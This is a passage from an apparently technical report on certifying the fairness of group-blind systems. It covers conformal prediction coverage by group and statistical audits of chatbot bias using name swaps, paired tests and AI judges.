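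where pₐ and p_b are now the groups' shares of the population. This is exactly Hou and Zhang's φ for demographic parity. The use of proxies is therefore a property of the best blind rule itself, and a better algorithm would not remove it. A cruder use of proxies doesn't even work reliably. Generali Lince and colleagues report that guessing each person's group and then applying a group-aware correction generally fails to achieve parity.

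The usual defense is that the lender fixes the rule in advance and applies it to everyone without knowing anyone's group. Lipton and colleagues concede that this fits the 2009 ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The US Supreme Court faulted a city for discarding a promotion exam after seeing the results by race, but left employers free to design a fair test beforehand. Their comparison with separate cut-offs is also less relevant where the law forbids such cut-offs. A lender there can only choose between blind rules, and the uncorrected rule uses the same inputs and may already harm people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

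That defense is stronger for some inputs than for others. It is hard to justify refusing a loan because of a browsing history that predicts gender and has no bearing on repayment. A lender can leave such inputs out when it estimates φ, and its certificate remains valid because the uniform bound and both of the less demanding tests hold for any estimate of φ. Leaving them out weakens the guess of the group, which usually means a larger λ and more errors for the same tolerance.

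## Conformal prediction sets and coverage in each group

Many systems give an estimate to a loan officer or a doctor, who then makes the decision. Conformal prediction adds a range or a list of possible answers to the estimate, and an auditor can ask whether these are as reliable for one group as for another.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the lender's model estimates each applicant's annual income from bank records, without being given their group. A loan officer wants a range that contains the true income with 90% probability. In split conformal prediction, the lender trains the model on one part of its records and sets the rest aside for calibration. For each of the n held-out applicants, it calculates a score, here the size of the model's error. The cut-off is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest, where α is 0.1 for a 90% range. A new applicant's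 range is the estimate plus or minus the cut-off.

With 19 held-out applicants and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th smallest error, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors are $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000, the cut-off is $12,000, and an applicant with an estimated income of $50,000 gets a range from $38,000 to $62,000. If the new applicant is exchangeable with the other 19 and no two errors tie, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it is at most $12,000 with probability 18/20, or 90%. A bad model makes the ranges wide, but the guarantee still holds. With fewer than nine held-out applicants, the required rank is higher than the number of held-out errors, so the range has to be infinite.

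The same steps work when the model chooses between answers. To predict repayment, the lender can define the score as one minus the probability that the model gave the true outcome. If the cut-off is 0.7, a new applicant's prediction set contains every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a predicted 90% chance of repaying gets the set {repay}. One with a 60% chance gets {repay, default}, which gives the loan officer very little information.

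Coverage is the probability that the range or set contains the true answer. This guarantee averages coverage over calibration samples, but the umbrella algorithm's stricter ranks would give a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration sample. Coverage is also averaged over applicants, which is the greater weakness for fairness.

### What overall coverage leaves out

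If group b makes up a tenth of applicants, a lender can reach 90% coverage with ranges that are always right for group a and always wrong for group b. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the overall guarantee can hold even if every error falls in one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose prediction ranges have 95% coverage overall but are never right for patients under 25.

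Real models can come close to this. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested image classifiers that had learned to recognize waterbirds from photographs in which the birds nearly always appeared over water. With a 90% coverage target, one ordinary model's prediction sets contained the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

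The overall figure hides this failure because the group is small. If a group makes up a share π of the population and overall coverage is exactly on target, then

target − group's coverage = (1 − π) · (coverage of everyone else − group's coverage).

Waterbirds on land were 2.5% of the calibration images. If coverage in a group that small is 51%, coverage of 91% on the other images is enough to meet the 90% target overall.

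Octadion and colleagues also tried training methods meant to raise the model's accuracy on its worst group. These often helped, but the choice of cut-off mattered far more. Coverage of the worst group differed between training methods by up to 36 points with one cut-off for all images, but by at most 2.4 points with a separate cut-off for each group.

### A cut-off for each group

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed equalized coverage as a fairness standard, meaning that the ranges should be right equally often in every protected group. The method can train one model on everybody, but it then sorts each group's errors separately and gives each group its own cut-off. The ranking argument applies within each group, so a group with n held-out members and no tied scores has coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 held-out members and a 90% target,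 coverage is between 90% and 91%.

They tested the method on survey records of 15,656 people, predicting each person's use of medical services. With one cut-off for everyone, the intervals covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate cut-offs for each group brought coverage to 90.4% and 90.2%, with intervals about 15% wider for white people, whose use of services was harder to predict. When the score let the interval's width vary from person to person, a single cut-off gave nearly equal coverage, at 90.5% and 89.4%. This model received race as an input, however, so the result does not show that a system blind to race would do as well.

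Separate cut-offs require the system to know each person's group when it makes the prediction, so most US consumer lenders can't use them. Octadion and colleagues tried guessing the group from the image instead. In 30 of 34 comparisons, coverage of the worst group stayed within two points of its coverage with true groups. But their guesses were very accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.945, compared with 0.65 for gender in the Taiwanese credit records. If the system assigns a member of the harder group to the easier one, that person gets a set that is too small, so the guarantee for guessed groups doesn't apply to the true groups. Octadion and colleagues advise against using guessed attributes to decide what happens to individuals.

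### The largest cut-off

A blind system can still guarantee a minimum level of coverage in every group. The lender needs group labels only for its calibration records. It calculates a cut-off for each group, as Romano and colleagues do, and applies the largest one to everybody.

To prove that this works, let S be the score of a new applicant from group g, let q_g be that group's cut-off, and let q* be the largest cut-off. Since q* is at least q_g, any score within q_g is also within q*, so

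P(S ≤ q* ∣ group g) ≥ P(S ≤ q_g ∣ group g) ≥ 1 − α.

The second inequality is the ordinary conformal guarantee within group g. The argument works for every group, whichever has the largest cut-off, and doesn't require knowing the new applicant's group. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove a more general version in which each group may have its own score and the applicant gets the union of the groups' sets. They point out that the guarantee still holds however the mix of groups changes, provided that the distribution within each group stays the same.

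The drawback is that most people get wider ranges than they need. Suppose 80% of applicants are in group a, where the errors in estimated income follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $6,000. In group b the standard deviation is $10,000. With enough records to ignore sampling error, a 90% coverage target gives these results.

| Method | Range for group a | Range for group b | Coverage, group a | Coverage, group b |
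|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all records | ± $11,300 | ± $11,300 | 94% | 74% |
| A cut-off for each group | ± $9,900 | ± $16,400 | 90% | 90% |
| Largest cut-off for everyone | ± $16,400 | ± $16,400 | 99.4% | 90% |

The largest cut-off makes group a's ranges two thirds wider than separate cut-offs would, and the two groups' coverage still differs by more than nine points. An auditor could certify that coverage is at least 90% in both groups, but not that it is equal within five points. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, no other cut-off would equalize coverage, because a blind system gives both groups the same ranges. Any range centered on the estimate will contain the true value more often for the group with smaller errors.

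Small groups cause a further problem. At a 90% target, a group with eight calibration records has an infinite cut-off, and under this method everyone else's cut-off is then infinite too. The lender would have to find more records or merge the group with another, and merging gives up the separate guarantee for that group.

Yang and Jin get smaller sets by learning a better score. For each applicant, the lender estimates how likely each answer would be if the person belonged to each group. The score is a weighted sum of these estimates, with more weight on the groups that are hardest to cover for someone with those inputs. Poor estimates make the sets larger, but coverage in each group is still guaranteed. In one set of simulations with three groups and six possible answers, the learned score made the sets 34% smaller on average than a plain union of the groups' sets. On medical survey data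 like Romano and colleagues', with race as the group, it gave shorter intervals than the plain union and brought the worse-covered group close to the target. The theorem guarantees only a minimum level of coverage in each group, although Yang and Jin describe the result as equalized coverage.

### Why nobody can promise coverage to every individual

An applicant might want a range that is 90% reliable for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out for numerical predictions. If a method guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, its ranges have infinite average length at almost every input, except at values that many people share. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) explains that this happens because, when inputs are continuous, no calibration record matches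 the new applicant exactly, so the data contain no information about how widely outcomes vary among people with those inputs.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share s of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that miss at most αs of the whole population, where α is the allowed miss rate in each subgroup. Even if every miss falls in one subgroup of share s, the miss rate there is at most αs/s = α. For α = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the lender gives everyone a 99% range.

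Their main theorem shows that, when the inputs are continuous, no method can do essentially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that would achieve overall coverage p if the lender knew the distribution. Any method with the subgroup guarantee has an average length of at least

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαs)

for whichever c between 0 and 1 makes this smallest. Setting c = 1 gives the crude method, while a smaller c corresponds to giving most people even wider ranges and a few people, chosen at random, an empty one. For bell-shaped errors with the same spread for everyone, the bound for subgroups of at least 10% is 57% longer than an ordinary 90% range. For subgroups of at least 1%, it is about twice as long.

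The trouble comes from subgroups that nobody would think to name. If no two applicants have the same inputs, some subgroup consists roughly of the applicants whose true outcomes fall outside their ranges. The group of everyone a model misclassified caused the same problem for error rates.

### Coverage for a chosen list of groups

The theorem doesn't apply if the lender fixes a limited collection of groups. For any such collection, Barber and colleagues give each applicant the largest cut-off among the sufficiently large groups containing that applicant. This guarantees coverage in all of those groups, and how much it lengthens the ranges depends on the collection's VC dimension. If that dimension is far below sn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration records, the ranges are nearly as short as if the lender had known the largest cut-offs in advance. Once an almost-everywhere version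 of the dimension reaches about 2n, guaranteeing coverage for every exchangeable dataset requires ranges at least as long as the crude method's. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) warns that taking the largest cut-off can give unnecessarily large sets, particularly when calibration records are scarce.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, avoid using the largest cut-off. An applicant's cut-off is the sum of one amount for each listed group the applicant belongs to, so a 23-year-old from a rural area gets the amount for people under 25 plus the amount for rural areas. The method chooses the amounts by quantile regression, so that about 1 − α of the errors in every group fall within the cut-offs. It refits them for each new applicant, trying out the possible answers. With a small random adjustment,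 coverage is exactly 1 − α in every group on any finite list, even if the groups overlap.

That guarantee is again an average over calibration samples. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies a simpler version that fits the amounts once and gives a high-probability guarantee for all d groups together. In its basic form, a group with a share P(G) of the population may fall short of the target by

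(4/P(G)) · (√((d/n) · log(n/d)) + t),

with a failure probability of at most exp(−nt²). For ten groups, 10,000 records and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the permitted shortfall is over 300 percentage points. The paper goes on to sharpen this bound, but a lender couldn't use the basic version as a certificate.

Both of these methods look up an applicant's groups from the model's inputs, so a blind lender can use them for age bands or regions, if it is allowed to use those inputs, but not for race. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces membership with a probability, so an applicant can count as 0.63 of a member of group A. The lender estimates these probabilities from calibration records that include each applicant's group.

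This gives the right coverage in the true groups only if the probabilities reflect all the information that the scores contain about membership. Probabilities based on the inputs alone can fail this condition. Suppose incomes in group A are harder to predict, even among applicants with identical bank records. A large error is then evidence that the applicant belongs to group A, but a probability based only on bank records ignores it. In principle, the lender can solve this problem by calculating the probability from both the inputs and the outcome, repeating the calculation for each candidate answer. In practice, the lender has to estimate those probabilities, and errors in them can leave a group's coverage below the target. The largest cut-off avoids this risk, so it is the safer basis for a certificate when the lender can accept wider ranges.

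### Groups learned from the data

Some recent methods search for the groups that need protection. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, select the attribute whose groups the ordinary prediction sets appear to treat worst, and enlarge the sets to correct for it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, object that this can miss groups defined by a combination of attributes, just as separate audits by race and by sex can. They train a neural network to find groups with low coverage, calibrate a set on each of several groups that the network identifies, and give everyone the union of these sets and the ordinary one.

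Because every applicant gets the same union, the system doesn't have to decide who belongs to a learned group. Xu and colleagues state a coverage theorem that assumes only exchangeable records. But the same calibration records are used to train the network and set the cut-offs, and the usual ranking argument is valid only if the groups don't depend on those records. A lender that needs a certificate would do better to split its data, learning the groups on one part and calibrating on the other. *Tilted Mondrian*, a method from October 2026, uses a fixed list of groups and is designed to reduce disparities between finer strata while maintaining coverage in each group.

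### Whether equal coverage is fair

In the table above, separate cut-offs achieved equal coverage by giving group b much wider ranges. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports randomized experiments that tested what happens when people rely on prediction sets. Participants identified occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some saw prediction sets from a single cut-off, some saw sets from a separate cut-off for each group, and some saw none.

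In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unequally the sets helped different groups. For each group, they calculated the factor by which the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. A disparity of 26% means that the highest factor was 1.26 times the lowest. They also repeated the experiments with language models in place of the participants.

| Task and groups | People, one cut-off | People, cut-off for each group | Language model, one cut-off | Language model, cut-off for each group |
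|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Emotion from speech, by gender | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

In all three tasks, equalizing coverage across groups made the benefit less equal, probably because the harder group gets larger prediction sets, which help less than small ones. The language models reproduced the direction of this effect but not its size, so they are a reasonable guide to which method is fairer but a poor guide to the size of the difference.

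Liu and colleagues then used language models to compare five conformal methods on these tasks and on predicting income brackets for people of different races. On all four datasets, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with a smaller gap in average set size and less equal under methods with a smaller gap in coverage. They conclude that designers should equalize set size instead of coverage. However, each trend is based on only five methods, which also differ in other ways, and no people took part in this comparison.

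Label-clustered conformal prediction, one of the fairer methods, suits a blind system because it never uses the person's group. It sets cut-offs by type of answer, so occupations that are similarly hard to recognize share a cut-off. On the biographies and the speech recordings, the gap in set size was smallest with two clusters. Another method, which limits the size of the sets directly, had even lower disparities on two datasets but improved accuracy less. Liu and colleagues did not test the largest cut-off. With ranges of fixed width, as in the income example, that cut-off gives both groups equally wide ranges and at least 90% coverage, but every range is as wide as the harder group requires.

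There is still a good case for equal coverage. A loan officer who sees "90%" on every range will be misled about a group whose ranges are right 74% of the time. Romano and colleagues argue that wider ranges for one group reflect a lack of information, which should push the developer to collect more data or find better inputs. They argue that hiding the difference would be worse. Octadion and colleagues recommend separate cut-offs for each group where coverage must be guaranteed, as under a regulatory minimum, but note that where a person acts on the set, its size affects the decision. They also cite a proof by Gao and colleagues that equal coverage and equal set size generally can't both hold.

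A minimum coverage rate in every group is therefore worth certifying, because it shows that the system's stated reliability holds for each group. Such a certificate is weak evidence that the resulting decisions are fair, and requiring exactly equal coverage can make them less fair.

Other definitions of fairness lead to different prediction sets. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome. In one of its examples, sets with equal coverage for men and women overall covered about 65% of low-income men and 55% of low-income women. According to the paper, the two standards can't both hold perfectly.

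*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) requires that a person's prediction set stay the same if their protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different. The method uses a causal model to work out what the person's inputs would have been in each group, combines the scores for these versions, for instance by averaging, and then applies split conformal prediction. Overall coverage is distribution-free, but the fairness property is not, because it depends on a correct causal model from which a person's hidden traits can be recovered exactly, and on those traits being independent of the protected attribute. The system also needs the person's actual group to calculate the alternatives, so it isn't blind to group membership.

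The choice between coverage and set size also affects what data an auditor needs. For a fixed system, the Hoeffding and exact certificates apply to coverage as they do to any other rate, but measuring coverage requires the true outcomes, which a lender lacks for the people it refused. Measuring set size doesn't require outcomes, so an auditor with group labels can compare the groups' average set sizes using all applicants. Repayment sets contain at most two outcomes, so the one-sided Hoeffding margin is at most twice the margin for a rate. With 1,000 applicants in each group and δ = 0.05, the auditor could certify the gap in average set size to within 0.11 outcomes.

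## Certifying language models and other open-ended systems

A credit model gives each applicant one of two answers, which an auditor can count, whereas a chatbot writes free text in reply to whatever people ask. The calculations for fixed models still apply to a chatbot, but only after the auditor has turned its conversations into countable records drawn from a known population.

### What the auditor has to fix

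Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans and receives no field for race or sex. Before testing whether it treats men and women alike, the auditor has to choose a population of prompts, such as the first messages customers sent in October. The auditor also needs a behavior to score, such as whether the reply encourages the customer to apply, and a person or program to score it.

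Auditors must also decide what "group" means. The chatbot may infer a customer's sex from a first name, a mention of a husband, writing style or a stored conversation. An audit can compare customers by the sex they report, or replies by the sex people associate with a name, and the two comparisons can give different results.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts a software-testing standard to this problem. Each test case records the purpose of the prompt, the preceding conversation, the prompts themselves, the fairness threshold and the model's settings. A test passes if its fairness score reaches the threshold. This specification makes the test repeatable, but a pass generalizes to a wider population only if the prompts are drawn at random from it.

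Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) built *Lumos*, a programming language in which an auditor specifies a distribution of prompts and draws independent samples from it. They used it to certify, with high confidence, that a model for images and text gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in rain. The certificate covers only the right turns that the program can generate. For an agent that acts over many steps, the natural unit to sample is a complete run from a fresh start, because runs that share a memory are not independent.

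### Real users or swapped names

In one design, the auditor draws customers at random and compares how often the chatbot encouraged men and women to apply. Customers should report their own gender, because guessing it from names brings back the errors of proxies. A customer with 30 conversations counts as one record, so the auditor uses one conversation per customer or averages across each customer's conversations. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 5.5 points, the same as for a credit model.

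This certificate applies to the customers the sample represents. It covers every way their identity could affect the replies, as well as differences in what they ask. If more women ask about loans they are unlikely to get, the chatbot will encourage fewer women to apply even if it ignores sex.

The other design, counterfactual prompting, removes those differences. The auditor sends each message twice, once with a woman's name attached and once with a man's, and compares the replies, without needing to know the real customer's sex. The certificate covers the average effect of swapping names from two particular lists on messages from one population. It doesn't cover the effects of differences in topic and writing style, which may matter more.

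A name can also have a different effect in a test than in use. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of that user's chats. If a name shifts some outcome by four points when the model has it, and those chats are typical, the shift averages 0.6 points across all chats.

A result for a prompt template, such as "Should {name} get this loan?", covers even less. Suppose questions like the template make up a share w of real use, with a gap of g. The gap across all use can then be anywhere from

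wg − (1 − w) to wg + (1 − w).

If w is 10% and g is zero, that range is −90 to +90 points. More samples from the template would not narrow it. The format of the question also matters, as it did in Chen and Xiao's résumé tests.

### A paired test

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 customer messages at random and sends each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's name, drawing both names again from the lists for each message. A reply counts as a yes if it encourages the customer to apply.

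| | Yes with the woman's name | No with the woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes with the man's name | 585 | 40 |
| No with the man's name | 25 | 350 |

The chatbot encourages 62.5% of the "men" and 61.0% of the "women", a gap of 1.5 points. The margin for two separate groups doesn't apply here, because the two replies to a message are not independent. The auditor instead scores each pair as +1 if only the man gets a yes, −1 if only the woman does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap. Since scores span a range of 2, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of

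m = √(2 · log(1/δ) / n),

which is 7.7 points for 1,000 pairs at δ = 0.05. The auditor can therefore certify only that the gap is below 9.2 points.

Exact intervals do much better because only 65 pairs differ. Ordinary 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals put the true share of "only the man" pairs at no more than 5.4% and the true share of "only the woman" pairs at no less than 1.6%. The gap is therefore below 3.8 points, which is small enough to certify a five-point tolerance. As in the two-group calculation, a certificate can be false only if one of two limits fails, and each fails with probability at most 2.5%.

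The certificate covers only the net effect. The chatbot changed its answer in 6.5% of pairs, and most of those changes cancelled out. A claim that a name almost never affects the answer would need an upper bound on how often the answer changes, but chatbots also change their answers at random.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an auditor can collect thousands of answers from a small set of prompts. With 50 prompts and 100 pairs of answers to each, n = 5,000 and the formula gives a margin of 3.5 points, which is valid for the average gap over those 50 prompts. For the average gap over the population the prompts came from, n is 50 and the margin is 35 points.

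The reason is that answers to the same prompt share whatever is peculiar to it. With k prompts and r pairs of answers to each, the variance of the measured gap is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/r) / k,

where σ_b² is the variance of the true gap between prompts and σ_w² is the average variance between repeated pairs for the same prompt. More answers shrink only the second term. If a phrase in one prompt happens to trigger a gap, asking 100 times will measure that gap precisely without showing how common such phrases are.

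### OpenAI's study of names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest published study of the second design, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus users, sorted most of them into 66 tasks, and generated new responses as if the users had other names. They tested six OpenAI models with 350 names associated with men or women and with four racial groups. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next.

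A second language model read each pair of responses and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such pairs. If a request for project ideas yields engineering projects half the time and teaching projects half the time, whatever the name, then a quarter of pairs will give engineering to the man and teaching to the woman, and another quarter will do the opposite. To correct for this, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the rate of pairs that match it, which gives a net rate of zero in this example.

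On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. In story writing it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Readers could therefore have inferred little about stories from a certificate for random chats, and a certificate for stories would have greatly overstated the problem in ordinary use.

The published intervals rely on large-sample approximations. For the 20,000 random chats, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.7 percentage points, many times the measured rate. But if the judge flagged 20 of 20,000 pairs, the exact upper limit on the rate it would flag in the whole population is only 0.15%. The judge gave probabilities, but an auditor can turn each into a yes or no by a random draw with that probability. Either limit would apply only to permitted, English-language chats by paying users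 in late 2023 and early 2024, and only to the effect of a name. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses differences in how groups write and what they write about.

Later work has questioned both the scoring and the reassuring result about training. The OpenAI team found that the final stages of training cut harmful gender stereotypes by a factor of 3 to 12. But *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that standard reinforcement learning widened differences in response quality between demographic groups while raising quality overall. The findings are compatible, since a model can stop producing stereotypes and still give one group better answers. They show that a certificate for one scored behavior doesn't extend to another.

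Demir and colleagues also object that the OpenAI study used the same standard for every task, whether or not the user's group was relevant to the answer. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether race or sex should affect the response. A claim of equal treatment makes sense only for the pairs in which the response should not depend on race or sex.

### Comparing a name change with a paraphrase

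Changing a name or a pronoun also changes the text, and language models react to small changes of any kind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed its answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of gender therefore came from the change in wording.

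Their method makes a demographic edit and a harmless paraphrase of each prompt, then tests whether the demographic edit changes the output more. The two edits must be similar in size, because heavier paraphrasing can itself change more answers. On one medical triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from altering 5% of the text to 60%. Repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt is too weak a baseline because it captures randomness but not sensitivity to wording. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling would produce, but 12 of those did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

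Yang and colleagues then reexamined earlier findings of bias. For 100 patient descriptions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five were for more colorful language, and none were for gender. In DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as loan approvals, none of 14 demographic comparisons remained significant on two Llama models.

These results don't certify the models. A non-significant result from 100 descriptions is weak evidence, as is a non-significant gap at a lender with few minority applicants. For the 919 exam questions, the paired Hoeffding margin is 8.1 points, so gender swaps could still change answers up to 8.9 points more often than paraphrases do. Yang and colleagues warn against reading their null results as proof of no effect, and their tests rely on large-sample approximations.

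The baseline matters most for claims about how often answers change. In a signed comparison, such as the lender's 1.5 points, random changes in both directions cancel, although a particular wording can still push answers one way. The same study found a real signed effect in short biographies, where rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. This shift was too small relative to the model's usual confidence to change many answers, and the gender swap changed answers only 0.7 points more often than a paraphrase did. A model could therefore pass a five-point test on its answers while leaning consistently toward one group.

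### Certificates for counterfactual bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) provide a finite-sample guarantee in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They start with a pair of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned and add the same randomly generated text in front of both. A bias detector labels the pair of responses as biased or unbiased. After 50 draws of the random text, the Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the probability of an unbiased pair with 95% confidence.

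Each certificate holds for one pair of prompts, one way of generating the added text, one model and one detector. The researchers issued certificates for 250 gender prompts and 48 race prompts. Even if all 50 draws are unbiased, the lower limit is only 93%, because

0.025^(1/50) = 0.929.

The model Vicuna-7B reached this limit on average when the added text was random. With one kind of added text based on known ways around safety training, the limits averaged 73% and 89%.

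Each interval can miss with probability up to 5%, so as many as 12 or 13 of the 250 could be expected to be wrong, and these averages therefore don't certify the 250 prompts together. They also don't cover ordinary customers, who don't put random strings in front of their questions. An auditor who wants a certificate for customers can use the same method but draw a new customer message for each of the 50 pairs. The result would then cover the population of messages, though a lower limit of 95% on the rate of unbiased pairs, at one-sided 95% confidence, requires at least 59 unbiased pairs.

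The guarantee also applies only to the gender detector's judgments. In a test, these matched people's judgments in 76% of cases. If they matched equally often on the certified prompts, a certified 93% could be as low as 69% by human judgment.

### Guarantees while the model writes

Conformal prediction offers guarantees at a different point, when the model chooses each token (a word or word fragment). In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) run a model on the original prompt and on a copy that masks words such as "she" or "Muslim". They blend the two sets of predictions and then allow only tokens that are likely enough under both the blend and the masked prompt. They use a calibration set to choose the cut-off so that the allowed tokens include the true next token with probability at least 1 − α, with α = 0.1 in the experiments.

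The theorem limits how often the filter wrongly excludes the true next token, but not how many biased tokens it lets through. A filter that allowed every token would satisfy the theorem, and if the calibration text contains stereotypes, the "true" tokens include them. The guarantee also averages over contexts exchangeable with the calibration data, whereas a chatbot continues its own text, which has no true next token. If the filter excludes every token, the method falls back on the most likely one, and Fayyazi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover this fallback.

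The guarantee for one token also does not extend to a whole answer. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss in ten tokens could be as high as 100%. Keeping that chance within 10% over 256 tokens, the length of the longest answers in the experiments, would require an α of 0.0004.

The method reduces measured bias. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap in selection rates on a hiring dataset fell from 18.4 to 11.8 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks. Most of the improvement seems to come from blending, which has no coverage guarantee of its own. Removing blending raised the average bias score from 0.129 to 0.171, while removing the conformal filter raised it to 0.149.

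### When the AI judge is wrong

People can't read a million responses, so most of these studies rely on an AI judge, and a certificate then bounds what the judge would report. Let p be the true share of poor answers in a group, s the share of poor answers that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The judge will report a rate of

s·p + f·(1 − p).

If a judge flags poor answers at the same rate s in both groups, and good answers at the same rate f, the measured gap is the true gap times s − f. With s at 80% and f at 10%, a true gap of five points is measured as 3.5 points, so a judge can produce a false certificate even when its error rates are equal across groups.

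If the judge's error rates differ between groups, it can report a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose 10% of answers are poor in both groups and the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of good answers to group a and 6% of those to group b, it reports rates of 10.8% and 14.4%. Unequal error rates can also hide a real gap. More data won't fix either problem, just as it won't when group membership is guessed.

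There is good reason to expect unequal errors. Demir and colleagues found that a reward model, a program that scores responses during training, gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male user. In the OpenAI study, the judge's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.67 for Black-white comparisons and 0.34 for Hispanic-white ones. The judge also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, which might be partly because it is worse at recognizing racial ones. Eloundou and colleagues write that judges from other companies did no better overall, though one Llama model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic-white comparisons. Human graders can disagree too. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports a pooled bias rate of 26%, with significant differences between graders.

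Hiding the group from the judge removes some of these errors. When the OpenAI team told the judge which response went to which group, the judge labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the team swapped the groups. The team then withheld the group labels and asked the judge to work out which response fitted which group. Demir and colleagues score both responses under the same prompt, after changing words such as "she" to match, so any bonus the judge gives to a prompt applies to both.

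To correct the remaining errors, people can label a random sample of responses from each group without seeing the judge's verdicts. The corrected rate is

judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample.

In the example, people who read 1,000 responses per group would expect to find 18 false alarms and 10 misses in group a, and 54 false alarms and 10 misses in group b. The judge's rates are therefore 0.8 and 4.4 points too high. Subtracting these errors gives 10% in both groups, which removes the gap. The sample must be drawn at random within each group from the audited population. The 50 response pairs that OpenAI used to check its judge on gender came from public chats and were chosen to span the range of ratings, so they measure agreement but can't correct the rate.

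The correction has its own sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the corrected gap a margin of 11 points, even with the judge's verdicts on another 10,000 responses per group, compared with 5.5 points for the human labels alone. The corrected gap has a wider margin because each correction can be −1, 0 or 1, which is twice the range of a label that can only be 0 or 1. A large-sample calculation slightly favors the correction, with a margin of 1.7 points compared with 2.2 for the labels alone. For a finite-sample certificate, the auditor in this example should use the human labels and ignore the judge.

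A judge is more useful for finding rare events. Suppose it flags 20 of 20,000 response pairs as stereotyped, and people confirm all 20, then read 1,000 random pairs from the rest and find no stereotypes. Splitting δ between the two parts gives exact upper limits of 0.15% for stereotypes the judge catches and 0.37% for those it misses. The auditor can certify a total rate below 0.52%, about five times the 0.1% that the judge flagged. Most of that limit comes from the sample of 1,000 unflagged pairs, so having people read more unflagged pairs would lower it much further than running the judge on another million.

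## Keeping a certificate valid after deployment

A certificate describes one model and one population at the time of the audit. Even if no one makes a mistake, it can become false when the applicant population changes, the developer updates the model, or applicants adapt to its decisions. The owner can also show the auditor one model and deploy another.

### When the applicants change

Suppose a blind lender approves 80% of applicants in a high-income band and 40% in a low-income band, whatever their group. Group b's incomes then fall.

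| | Group a in the high band | Group b in the high band | Approval rate, group a | Approval rate, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the audit | 60% | 50% | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| A year later | 60% | 40% | 64% | 56% | 8 points |

The model and each group's approval rate within each band are unchanged, but the gap has doubled. A certificate for a five-point tolerance was correct at the audit and is now false. The gap in this example is 40 points times the difference between the groups' high-band shares. If the high-band share had fallen by ten percentage points in both groups, the gap would still be four points.

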